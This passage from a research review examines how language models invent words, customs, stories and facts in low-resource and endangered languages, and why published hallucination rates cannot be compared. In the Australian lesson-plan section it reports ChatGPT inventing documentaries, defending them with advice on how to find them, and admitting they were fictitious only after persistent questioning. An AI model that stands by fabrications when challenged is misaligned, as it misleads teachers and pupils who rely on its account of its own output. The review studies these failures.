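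*Irish-BLiMP* (McGiff, Nguyen and Nikolov, 2025) tests a related skill, grammar, using 1,020 pairs of Irish sentences, one grammatical and one not. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, with 73.5 per cent correct, while fluent speakers scored 90.1 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so GPT-5 closed a little over half the gap between chance and fluent speakers. However, a model that applies Irish grammar rules correctly, such as softening a consonant, can still apply them to a noun that doesn't exist.

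*BYOL* (2026) compares models' answers to the same general-knowledge questions in English and in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. Accuracy fell by more than 50 per cent when the questions were in Inuktitut. Translating them into English first with a purpose-built program recovered some of the loss, with gains of 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 11.5 per cent for GPT-5, which suggests that much of the problem was understanding the language. A model that cannot follow a question in Inuktitut is unlikely to choose its own Inuktitut words well, though the test did not measure this.

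The best sign of real improvement comes from *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), in which models translate texts through sequences of languages and back again. Google's Gemini-3-Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 75.4 on sequences of low-resource African and South American languages, where the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 43.7. At least one model could therefore produce usable translations where its competitors largely failed, a difference that a general finding about language models would have hidden.

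This may apply only partly to endangered languages, because the low-resource languages in the test may not be endangered and a round trip can hide invented words. A model that always uses the same wrong word may translate it back correctly, as GPT-3 often did. Repeating the five-word test on a newer model would be a simple way to measure progress since 2022, but none of these studies does so.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

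These results can't be combined into one hallucination rate for small languages because the studies count different things. Nguyen and Anderson's 85 per cent is a share of language varieties, the Irish study's 0.86 is the number of invented forms per 1,000 tokens, and the figure for the tractor sentences is a share of sentences. *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), which covers a language of southern India, reports the share of answers that contain forbidden words from Kannada, Tulu's larger neighbour.

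The hallucination rate for the same output can vary greatly with the unit used. Suppose a model invents words at random at Mini's published rate of 2.14 per 1,000 tokens and writes answers of 200 tokens each. Its hallucination rate would be about 0.2 per cent per token, but about 35 per cent of its answers would contain at least one invented word.

How often models invent words also depends on the task, even in a language with plenty of text. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports on models writing rhymed Greek poetry while a program checked the rhymes. Claude 4.5 invented words at a high rate, apparently because ordinary vocabulary did not supply the rhymes it needed. Most were plausible, such as *πυραφί* ("fire-coloured"), which follows the pattern of the real word *χρυσαφί* ("gold-coloured"). Such a word might be welcome in a poem but would be an error in a Greek textbook. An average rate across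 this task and news translation would not be accurate for either.

Studies also differ in who decides which words are wrong. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), a model wrote Javanese with words from a dictionary based mainly on the Yogyakarta variety. The annotator spoke the Arekan dialect and found some of these valid words unfamiliar, so counting every unfamiliar word as an error would have overstated the number of errors.

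Using another model as the judge can reverse a ranking. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares systems that write Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. On a five-point scale for language quality, the AI judges gave the old GPT-2 a score of 2.66 and the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B a score of 2.56. Three native speakers gave them 2.33 and 3.82. The speakers read only 100 texts across six systems, but their ranking is more credible because they know Bashkir and the gap between the two systems' scores is large.

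*ELR-1000* (2025) tested six models on translating recipes from endangered languages of India into English. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also the AI judge. The test can reveal words that a model misunderstands, but not words it would invent in the endangered language, because the models write only in English.

Even for one model and one measure, hallucination rates can vary too much between languages for an average to be useful. *CWoMP* (2026) includes results for GlossLM, a program that labels the parts of each word with their meaning or grammatical role. A label counted as hallucinated if it never appeared in the training data for that language. The rate was 0.42 per cent for Nyangbo, a language of Ghana, and 44.84 per cent for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia for which GlossLM had very few training sentences. Some of the Gitksan labels may have been correct but missing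 from the small training sample, though this is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

GlossLM hallucinated 4.27 per cent of all labels across the seven languages in the test. This pooled rate is low because Gitksan, where nearly one label in two was hallucinated, contributes few of the labels. Giving each language equal weight, as Chang and Bafna do in their benchmark, would raise the rate to 9.6 per cent. Someone who relied on the pooled rate when labelling Gitksan sentences with GlossLM would greatly underestimate the number of hallucinated labels.

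## What is known about invented genealogy, oral history and custom?

No one seems to have published a hallucination rate for genealogy, oral history or ceremony in any endangered language. The nearest evidence comes from a classroom test in Australia, a study that scored models' cultural references in Indigenous American languages, and tests of cultural knowledge in larger languages such as Igbo. There is little research on the subject, and it is recent. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025), a systematic review, found no peer-reviewed studies of what generative AI in universities means for Indigenous communities.

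### Lesson plans in Australia

Copilot's invented phrases came from a wider test in which Alterator and colleagues asked Copilot and ChatGPT for help with teaching Indigenous content. Australia's national curriculum requires teachers to include this content, but more than half of those over 35 say they lack confidence with it. The researchers started with simple requests and made them more complex, to imitate teachers with different levels of knowledge about Indigenous protocols.

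ChatGPT made a different mistake with the Welcome to Country. It called the request "wonderful" and "respectful", then gave guidance for an Acknowledgement of Country but kept calling it a Welcome. A teacher who followed this guidance could have announced a Welcome without a traditional owner of the land to give it. Checking the words against a dictionary would not have caught the error, because ChatGPT had used the wrong name for the ceremony.

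For a lesson on Indigenous Australians in the Second World War, ChatGPT listed documentaries, none of which exist. It had mixed real titles from unrelated resources, much as it built Irish words from real stems and endings. When the researchers questioned the list, ChatGPT gave detailed advice on how to find the films, whereas Copilot had quietly dropped its phrases when challenged. ChatGPT said the films did not exist only after persistent questioning, so asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor check.

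The researchers also checked the chatbots' output against YARNS and the AIATSIS Guide, two frameworks for choosing Indigenous teaching resources that cover authorship, attribution and sensitivity. The output consistently fell short, partly because it did not acknowledge who held the knowledge. This omission would be a fault even if the statements were true, and it makes false statements harder to catch because a reader who doubts a custom has no named person or community to ask.

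The full paper appeared in a special issue of the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*, according to *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*, an announcement by La Trobe, the lead researcher's university. Neither the announcement nor the researchers' own article gives the number of prompts, a scoring scale or the model versions, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

### Indigenous languages of the Americas

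*The Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Use of Indigenous American Languages* (Lucas, Burgueño and colleagues, 2025), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, reports scores for five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3. The languages were Quechua, Guaraní, Aymara, Nahuatl, K'iche', Mapuche and Tupi-Guaraní, with Catalan and Basque for comparison. The models had to write articles and emails and summarise documents, with both a short and a detailed prompt for each task.

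The scores run from 0 to 10, with Spanish fixed at 10 as the reference. "Behaviour" covers cultural bias, offensive content and whether the tone suits the occasion. The last column shows cultural bias alone, where 10 means the model brought in no bias from other cultures.

| Language | Expression | Understanding | Behaviour | Overall | Cultural bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quechua | 4.53 | 4.48 | 2.15 | 3.72 | 2.20 |
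| Nahuatl | 3.70 | 3.77 | 2.80 | 3.42 | 0.93 |
| Guaraní | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.73 | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| Aymara | 3.08 | 2.48 | 2.02 | 2.53 | 2.47 |
| K'iche' | 0.42 | 0.43 | 2.90 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Basque | 7.58 | 6.03 | 7.15 | 6.92 | 8.00 |
| Catalan | 8.62 | 8.02 | 9.12 | 8.58 | 9.20 |

Basque has about a tenth as many speakers as Quechua, so the number of speakers cannot explain the gap between them. The table leaves out Mapuche and Tupi-Guaraní because the study gives no scores for them. They are the two smallest languages in the test, with about 150,000 and 20,000 speakers, and arguably matter most here. K'iche' is also in decline, because parents in Guatemala are now much less likely to pass it on to their children.

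About 54 per cent of answers in the Indigenous languages were "apparently correct", 35 per cent were in the wrong language, usually Spanish or English, and the remaining 11 per cent mixed languages or repeated themselves in a loop. Since these figures add up to 100 per cent, an answer seems to have counted as apparently correct if it was in the right language and had no obvious fault, so it could still have contained an invented custom.

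The models also tended to explain natural phenomena with myths, about twice as often in Quechua as in Guaraní. When the researchers asked in Quechua how the world was created, the answers referred to Pachamama (the Andean earth mother), the sun god, rain or thunder. Lucas and colleagues treat this as a bias that makes the models less useful for finding scientific information. It isn't clear that the answers were fabricated. Pachamama is a real figure in Andean belief, and a question about how the world was created invites a creation story. Only Quechua storytellers could say whether anyone tells the models' versions.

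The cultural bias score has a similar limitation. A model could score badly for accurately describing a Spanish wedding in Nahuatl and might score well for making up a Nahua wedding rite. The broader behaviour score is even harder to interpret. The models could barely write K'iche', yet it has the highest behaviour score of the five Indigenous languages because its answers scored 5.33 for avoiding offensive content and 4.67 for suitable tone, which outweighed the 0.80 for cultural bias.

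### How far to trust the American scores

Three tasks, two prompt lengths and five models make 30 answers per language. The published percentages fit this number. For example, 37 per cent of the Guaraní answers were in Spanish, which would be 11 out of 30. One answer more or less would change a language's figure by over three percentage points, so the small differences among the Indigenous languages may not mean much. Large gaps, such as the one between Basque and Quechua, could still be meaningful.

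The prompts are another weakness. The researchers used machine translators instead of having speakers write the prompts. Failing that, they used whichever language model translated best, judged partly by back-translation and partly by the quality of the answers it could then produce. Clumsy translations would make a model look worse than it is, because a speaker would have asked more clearly, but choosing translations that lead to good answers would make it look better. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

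Back-translation also limits the more detailed part of the study, a questionnaire on 14 areas such as humour, bias and self-description. The researchers translated the answers into Spanish to score them, but could do this only for languages with online translators, such as Quechua and Guaraní. Their charts show "estimated" values for the rest. The finding about myths comes from the questionnaire, so it rests on machine translations, which can be unreliable, as GPT-3's word lists showed.

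According to the acknowledgements, interpreters of Nahuatl, Aymara, Mapuche, Quechua and Guaraní helped to evaluate the models. The acknowledgements list nobody for K'iche' or Tupi-Guaraní, so it is unclear who judged the K'iche' answers. The text and tables are also inconsistent in places. For example, the text ranks Quechua best for cultural bias, but Aymara has a higher score in the table.

The three people who researched and wrote the study work for LLYC, a communications and public affairs consultancy, and Microsoft sponsored it. One of the five models was Microsoft's Phi-3, but the score tables pool the models, so readers cannot compare it with its competitors. The study also recommends a consortium that would include technology companies. This is a good reason to want an independent repeat, preferably with newer models and prompts written by speakers. It does not show that the scores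 are wrong, and a sponsor has little obvious reason to want its own model to do badly.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many tests of cultural knowledge use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) measured how much this format can miss. They used community sources to write 296 questions on subjects including kinship, funerals, proverbs and oral tradition, and native speakers checked the questions. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Eight models answered every question by choosing one of four options. For a sample of 59 questions, the models also had to explain the answer in two to four sentences, and a native-speaking linguist marked the explanations.

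On these 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 per cent of its explanations were fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2 per cent of the time, and 26.0 per cent of its explanations were fully correct. None of the other six models got more than 4.5 per cent of its explanations fully correct.

One of several reasons for such a gap is that a model may be able to rule out wrong options without knowing anything about the culture. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and one that can rule out two of them will be right half the time. One Igbo proverb means that people share resources first in the extended family and then in the nuclear family. One wrong option is that resources must be divided into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who has never heard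 of the Igbo might reject that as an unlikely message for a traditional proverb. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 99.0 per cent of the time when everything was in English, which suggests that many of the wrong options were too easy to spot.

A model answering a multiple-choice question can't invent anything, because it only picks from answers the examiners wrote, including any false customs. In free text it has to supply the meaning of a ritual itself, and if it hasn't learned the meaning, it can make one up. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for African languages, scored 88.2 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, but in its explanations it invented social labels and gave rituals the wrong meanings.

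The linguist gave "hallucination" as the main verdict on 93 per cent of the English explanations and judged only 4 per cent correct. When the questions were in Igbo, fewer answers were readable inventions and more broke down, for example into endless repetition. Most models' cultural accuracy did not differ significantly between English and Igbo, so they seem to have lacked the knowledge in both languages. But Gemini's average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo.

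The 93 per cent is the nearest thing to a fabrication rate for custom, but it comes from a single rater, who gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for cultural richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be rich if it is wrong, but the rater may not have separated the two. Explaining a custom is also harder than recognising it, so a human student would show part of the gap too. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old models, and newer ones may do better. Igbo, with about 30 million speakers, is a low-resource language but not an endangered one. A language with a few hundred speakers would probably be harder for the same models, though nobody has run this test on one.

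Using another model as the judge would make such tests cheaper, but Gemini's judgments of cultural accuracy here were much too lenient and hardly matched the linguist's at all. Its judgments of language quality matched the linguist's closely.

### Knowing a custom and using it in a story

A model may also get a custom wrong in a story even if it can answer a direct question about it. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) had six models write 540 stories set in particular Indian cities, towns and villages, in English and 13 Indian languages, and asked 108 people from those places to mark anything that misrepresented their culture. These readers found at least one fault in 88 per cent of the stories and an average of 5.4 per story.

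Earlier discussions with readers of GPT-4 stories revealed such faults. One story included a wedding ritual called Kashi Yatra, which a reader said was not part of their culture. In another, the hero went to a nonexistent market in the city of Guntur. A third called an aunt *Phuphaji*, a word for the husband of one's father's sister. The word is real but misused, so anyone who used the story to work out how the characters were related would get it wrong.

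The researchers then turned the marked faults into questions, and the models answered 76.9 per cent correctly in English and 59.8 per cent in Indian languages. The models could therefore correctly answer questions about many of the facts they had got wrong in their stories, so a high score on a knowledge test does not show that a model's stories will be accurate.

The 88 per cent includes clichés, spelling mistakes and breaks in logic, so it is not a rate of fabrication. Stories in the languages with the least text had about four times as many faults as English ones, but much of the increase came from linguistic errors. They had fewer cultural inaccuracies, at 0.4 per story compared with 0.8 in English. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this to the stories mentioning fewer local foods, rituals and objects. A model can thus lower its error count by writing vaguely. A fair measure would divide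 the errors by the number of specific claims, as the researchers did when they compared models. Gemini 2.5 Pro misrepresented 4.5 per cent of the cultural items in its stories, and Aya 32B misrepresented 11.4 per cent.

### Oral tradition

*TALES* asked models for new stories, so they were free to invent the plots. A traditional story is different because people already tell it. Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for stories from three traditions: the epic of Pabuji, which performer-priests in Rajasthan sing beside a painted scroll; classical Tamil poetry; and Bengali folk tales. A program then converted the 54 resulting texts and 42 passages from published English versions into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used these to measure how similar the texts and passages were.

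On average, the models' stories were closer to the tradition Rathore asked for than to the other two. They also resembled one another more than Rathore expected from such different traditions, with similarity scores between 0.52 and 0.66, where 1 means identical. This suggests the models were drifting towards a general "Indian story".

But similarity is a poor test of fabrication. If a model invented an episode in which Pabuji rescues cattle in the Marwar desert, its names and theme would make it score as similar to the real epic, even though no priest had ever sung it. A genuine episode missing from the 11 reference passages might score lower. Rathore also found that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced less faithful stories than English prompts, with similarity falling from 0.73 to 0.47 for the Pabuji epic. But the reference texts were in English, so the drop may be partly due to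 the change of language.

For smaller peoples, the evidence consists of single cases. In *AI, Reconciliation, and Settler Teachers' Mediated Morality*, Groten, Adams and Kowalchuk discuss a Canadian teacher who used ChatGPT to generate Cree star stories for a primary school science unit. They study the ethics of doing so, but don't determine how many of the stories, or which parts, Cree storytellers would recognise.

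### Genealogy and answers that nobody has written down

Genealogy is the least studied of these topics. No published test seems to measure how many ancestors models invent when asked for real lines of descent, such as Māori *whakapapa*. The Igbo questions on kinship concern customs, which a model could learn from general descriptions of Igbo life, but those descriptions won't include the name of a particular person's great-grandmother. The theory of facts that occur once in the training text predicts that models will do badly on genealogy.

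Where archives exist, people can check a model's claims about the past. The AI Hallucinations Project's *Final White Paper* describes a catalogue of more than 140 errors that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude made about Black American and Puerto Rican history, including a category called "Invented figure". The team checked each answer against collections such as the Schomburg Center for Research in Black Culture. These are not histories of endangered languages, and a catalogue of errors alone does not give an error rate. It does show that newer models still invent people from the past, and that the team needed a good archive to expose them.

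Standard tests of factual accuracy depend on written records in the same way. SimpleQA, the test on which o4-mini often guessed, accepts only questions with a single, indisputable answer. Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found that 117 of the questions are about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and traced them to one contributor. This format suits founding dates in official records but not people's memories of a place before it became a municipality, especially if those memories conflict. Adding questions about more countries would not solve this problem if the new questions also needed a single, indisputable answer.

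Zahra and colleagues overstate when they write that every question requires verification in English-language archives, because the score they gave every question means "primarily English; alternatives exist". Their point about the single answer does not depend on the claim about archives.

There may be no complete answer key for an unwritten genealogy. Suppose a model names ten ancestors in a person's line, and the family confirms six, rejects one and cannot judge the other three because the relative who knew them has died. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the names are then false, and further work on the model will not narrow that range. The error rate also depends on whether names or whole lines are counted, since one false link makes the whole line wrong. Two branches of a family may remember the same ancestor differently, so an examiner who picks one version will mark the other as an invention.

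Uzor and colleagues changed or removed any question on which their Igbo speakers disagreed. This makes the marking fairer but leaves out knowledge that differs between villages or families, which may be a large part of oral history. Bhagat and colleagues let local readers mark whatever was wrong, so they didn't need an answer key. People who hold a genealogy or a story could do the same with a model's version, if they were willing. But they might leave an error unmarked because they had not noticed it or because cultural protocol kept them from correcting it.

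## Do models hallucinate more in languages with less text?

Models usually hallucinate more in languages with less text, but not on every measure. None of the rates published so far is for a clearly endangered language. Two studies that address the question directly reached different results. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimated rates for 30 languages and found no link with how much text each language has online. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026), which introduces the MultiWikiQHalluA dataset, found rates many times higher in Icelandic than in English.

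### Thirty languages and no trend

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues selected Wikipedia articles in each language that had at least 2,000 characters and a good record of collaborative editing. GPT-4 wrote up to two questions about each article, 51,133 in all. The researchers tested 11 open models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on these questions. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and had to answer from memory.

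A detector, itself a retrained Llama 3 model, then compared each answer with Wikipedia and flagged the tokens it judged false or unsupported. Detectors miss some errors and raise false alarms, so the researchers corrected the count:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. To measure both, the researchers had GPT-4 write answers in each language and insert errors, then checked which errors the detector caught. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked errors by hand.

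Averaged over all languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 7 to 12 per cent of tokens. Sindhi, with only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, 5.83 per cent, and Hebrew had the highest, 16.81 per cent. The rates did not correlate with a language's number of Wikipedia articles or with its share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The Inter-American Development Bank's scores for Indigenous languages, however, did correlate with Wikipedia size. Models that officially support more languages hallucinated more, but this result was barely statistically significant, with only six model families to compare.

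The correction strongly affects the ranking. In Hebrew, the detector caught only 33 per cent of the inserted errors, with a precision of 83 per cent, so the formula turns every 100 flagged tokens into about 251. Without the correction, the rate would be roughly 6.7 per cent for Hebrew and 4.9 per cent for Sindhi. Most of the gap between the two languages therefore comes from an estimate of what the detector missed. That estimate may be right, but it assumes that the detector misses natural errors as often as it misses those GPT-4 inserted.

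As a check, the researchers used the human labels to recalculate the rates for three models in the five hand-marked languages. The two sets of estimates correlated strongly (0.83), but they would tend to agree anyway because both start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the correction. For Llama 3 in German, using the human labels lowered the rate from 11.5 to 8.7 per cent. All five languages have plenty of text, so the check provides little evidence about Sindhi.

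### Higher rates in Icelandic

Thoresen and Smart gave models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage. They counted anything the passage did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. They trained a detector for each language on correct answers and on false versions in which GPT-5-mini had changed facts, dates or numbers. They then tested five models on English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, has 0.6 billion parameters, and the others have 12 to 70 billion.

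| Language | Hallucinated tokens, smallest model | Hallucinated tokens, larger models | Answers with a hallucination, smallest model | Answers with a hallucination, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 1–2% | 7% | 1–3% |
| German | 9% | 3–5% | 17% | 4–6% |
| Danish | 17% | 7–8% | 52% | 8–13% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 15–20% | 60% | 18–27% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic and best in English. The amount of text can't fully explain this, because German has a vast amount and its hallucination rates were still at least twice those in English.

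These figures are not corrected for the detectors' mistakes. Thoresen and Smart report detector accuracy only for Danish and German, where it was about 90 per cent, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in smaller languages. Splitting words into more tokens could also increase false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of tokens at random, a correct answer of 10 tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a false alarm, and one of 20 tokens has about an 18 per cent chance. They describe the detectors as well calibrated on correct answers but give no figure for Icelandic, so false alarms could account for an unknown share of the Icelandic rate.

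### Counting tokens, answers or facts

Whether a model appears to hallucinate more in a language with less text can depend on the measure. Suppose a model writes a 200-token answer in English with 10 false tokens, and a 40-token answer in a smaller language with 4. The English answer has a lower rate of false tokens (5 per cent, against 10 per cent) but more of them in total. If each answer is counted only as containing an error or not, the two languages score the same.

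Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better. Those answers contained more false tokens in total, but the share of false tokens did not depend on length.

Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of tokens. They had six open models write biographies of the same 485 well-known people in 19 languages. Another model split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. The measure, FActScore, is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, with a deduction for biographies containing fewer than ten facts.

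When the researchers wrote the prompts in each language and checked the facts against English Wikipedia, the average score was 71.8 per cent for English and 47.6 per cent for the low-resource group, which included Tamil and Swahili. Biographies averaged 82 facts in English and 34 in the low-resource group. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 59 supported and 23 unsupported facts in an English biography, compared with 16 supported and 18 unsupported in a low-resource one.

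The choice of reference also changes the score. For high-resource languages such as French and Japanese, the average score fell from 69.3 to 58.5 per cent when Chataigner and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia in the same language instead of English Wikipedia. One likely reason is that less detailed articles confirm fewer facts. They also checked Wikipedia's own summaries in other languages against the English ones, and these scored well below 100 per cent, so the method can mark text that people wrote for Wikipedia as partly false. In very small languages, the reference may be unreliable because some of their Wikipedia pages are machine translations.

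Low-resource languages do not always score badly. *Multi-FAct* (2024) applied the same kind of measure to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that Swahili was among the highest-scoring languages, along with English, Spanish, French and German. In one comparison, Bengali scored 0.58 and English 0.61, although the Bengali answers were shorter and contained fewer facts.

### Refusals and replies in the wrong language

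A model can also achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. Earlier work recorded low rates in Swahili and Yoruba because models often replied that they did not know. In that test, models had to judge whether several passages contained the answer to a question. The hallucination rate was the share of unanswerable questions for which a model claimed to have found the answer. To catch excessive caution, the researchers also recorded how often models missed an answer that was there.

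Models also often reply in the wrong language, and studies differ in how they treat this. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a hallucination. The researchers tested 14 open models on 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. When the instructions were in English, each model gave between 22 and 47 per cent of its replies in the wrong language. The average score over all models and tasks was 0.23 out of 1. It rose to 0.385 when the researchers marked each answer in the language the model had used and allowed small differences in spelling. Some of the answers counted as hallucinations were therefore correct but in the wrong language.

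Mathematics scores in this test were about 0.23 in all five languages, so English did not lead on every task. It did lead widely on questions that make no sense, such as who the Prime Minister of Gujarat is (Indian states have chief ministers), where models scored 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. Models seem to have been less likely to reject a bad question in the Indian languages, whereas they had often been cautious in Swahili and Yoruba.

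Chataigner and colleagues removed replies in the wrong language before scoring. Their models rarely wrote in Javanese when asked to, so the Javanese score covers only the few replies that remained. The problem is common in African languages too. According to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), a model that responded well in Swahili frequently failed or switched to English in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara.

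These choices can change a hallucination rate severalfold. Suppose a model receives 100 questions in a small language. It answers 20 correctly and 15 falsely in that language, declines to answer 25, and answers 40 in English. Its hallucination rate is 15 per cent of all questions, 43 per cent of its answers in the right language, or 55 per cent of all questions if replies in English count as hallucinations.

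### Do detectors also get worse?

Most of these rates depend on an automatic detector, and a detector that misses more errors in a small language makes the model look better in that language. If 10 per cent of tokens are false in each of two languages, and the detector catches 80 per cent of the false tokens in one and 50 per cent in the other, the uncorrected rates will be 8 and 5 per cent.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, compared hallucination detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They gave four open models multiple-choice exam questions and asked them about capitals, countries and official languages. For example, Llama 70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English or German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

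Datta and colleagues' best detectors were small classifiers that used a model's internal activity as it began to answer. The researchers trained them on answers already marked right or wrong, then scored them by how often they rated a false answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77 per cent in English and about 28 per cent in Bengali, but the score of one type of classifier fell only from 79 to about 74. The models' internal activity apparently still showed signs of uncertainty when their answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that detection declines less because it requires only a yes-or-no decision, whereas answering requires choosing each token from a large vocabulary.

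The detector's score fell more on the exam questions than on the other questions. In the humanities, it was 22 per cent lower in Bengali than in English, and accuracy was 36 per cent lower. Some apparent errors on the other questions may have been spelling variants, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer. Manual checks matched this marking in more than 88 per cent of cases outside English, so spelling is unlikely to explain most of the drop in accuracy.

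The detectors worked well only when their training data included the language being tested. When the researchers trained a similar classifier on English alone, its average score on questions about capitals fell from 80 in English to about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu, which is close to guessing. Adding examples from the other languages recovered most of the loss. The training set for each type of question had about 2,000 examples per language, which would be hard to collect and check for a language with only a few elderly speakers.

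Detectors without such training do worse in smaller languages. In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) asked four open models to judge statements from South African government web pages, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had altered half of the statements. The models scored 8.5 to 16 points lower in isiXhosa, isiZulu, Sesotho and Sepedi than in English. In these four languages, they missed about 22 per cent of the errors they had caught in English but wrongly flagged only about 5 per cent of the true statements they had accepted in English. A study that used these models as detectors would therefore tend to undercount errors in the four African languages.

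Gemma 3's scores in the African languages also varied by type of error. It scored 83 for altered numbers but only 68 for altered names of people and organisations, the kind of error that would matter most in a genealogy.

*MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports a similar decline for another detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly as accurate in French as in English, less accurate in Bangla (Bengali) and least accurate in Amharic, which matches the order of the languages' shares of the models' training text. But detectors do not always work better in languages with more text. In the 30-language study, the detector caught 69 per cent of inserted errors in Sindhi, about twice its rate in Hebrew.

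### Why the two studies disagree

Answer length explains little of the disagreement, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues and Thoresen and Smart both report rates per token. Abstention probably explains little of it too. Of 60 German and Arabic answers that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read by hand, 5 per cent were "I don't know". Even if this reply was more common in Sindhi, a ten-token refusal would barely change a rate that depends mostly on long answers. Abstention could still indirectly lower the rate if models declined the hard questions and answered the easy ones.

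The two tests also require different skills. A model can answer a question from memory without having read much Sindhi, if it learned the fact in English and can express it in Sindhi. In the Icelandic test, the passage contained the answer, so reading Icelandic well mattered more than knowing the fact. Reading may depend more on the amount of Icelandic text in the training data, although neither study tested this.

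Synthetic test data is a more serious problem, and it may have skewed the two results in opposite directions. An unreliable correction adds noise to the 30 estimates, which could hide a real trend. In the Icelandic study, uncorrected false alarms could exaggerate a trend or create one.

Obaid ul Islam et al. drew questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so models answered different questions in Sindhi and in Hebrew. The Sindhi questions came from the 519 articles that passed the filters, which may have covered easier or more famous subjects. Chataigner et al. and Datta et al. used the same people or questions in every language, and both found clear gaps. Their results are stronger evidence that models make more errors in languages with less text, because differences in subject can't explain the gaps.

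Asking the same questions in every language also introduces a bias. Most of the 485 people in the biography test were American or English-speaking, so the test measured how well models express widely published facts in other languages, not what they know about Tamil or Javanese life.

The studies probably disagree mainly because they chose different languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted to cover more language families, but GPT-4 wrote Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil too badly to build test data in them. Their finding therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write fairly well. If hallucination rises sharply below that level, their study could not have detected it. Thoresen and Smart studied four languages, all Germanic, which is too few to separate the effect of the amount of text from other differences between languages.

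Evidence from translation suggests that models may hallucinate more in languages with less text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that hallucinations were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two of the lowest-scoring languages in its tests. Some translations had nothing to do with the source sentence, and others built a new text around a single word from it. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, and others were racist, violent or misleading. The researchers examined only a sample of the output and did not report a hallucination rate.

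### What this means for endangered languages

None of the languages with a published rate in these studies is clearly endangered. Swahili, Bengali, isiZulu and Odia each have millions of speakers, and Icelandic is spoken by children and used in Iceland's schools and government. Basque is the closest to endangered among the 30 languages, but it is taught in schools and has a written record, so it is a poor guide to a language that only grandparents speak. Latin has no community of native speakers, but it has two thousand years of writing. GPT-4 wrote Aymara too badly for it to be included. Thoresen and Smart's dataset covers 215 languages and may include endangered ones, but they have published results for only four.

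The 30-language result is therefore no reason to expect a rate of 7 to 12 per cent in a language such as Koryak or Seke. Based on the other studies, a model will probably give fewer correct facts in an endangered language than in English, and it will often fail to answer in that language at all. It is harder to predict whether a larger share of what it writes will be false, because a model that writes very little, or often declines to answer, can have a low rate. The studies mostly used small or older open models, so newer ones may do better in languages for which they have enough text.

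Even a reliable rate of this kind would leave out much of the fabrication that concerns speakers. Thoresen and Smart trained their detectors on changed facts, dates and numbers, and Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained theirs on false or unsupported statements. Neither group designed its training set to include invented words. If a model stated a true fact using an invented word such as *tendeann*, a detector that compared the answer with a Wikipedia article might not flag it.

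## Does training for truthfulness and safety carry over between languages?

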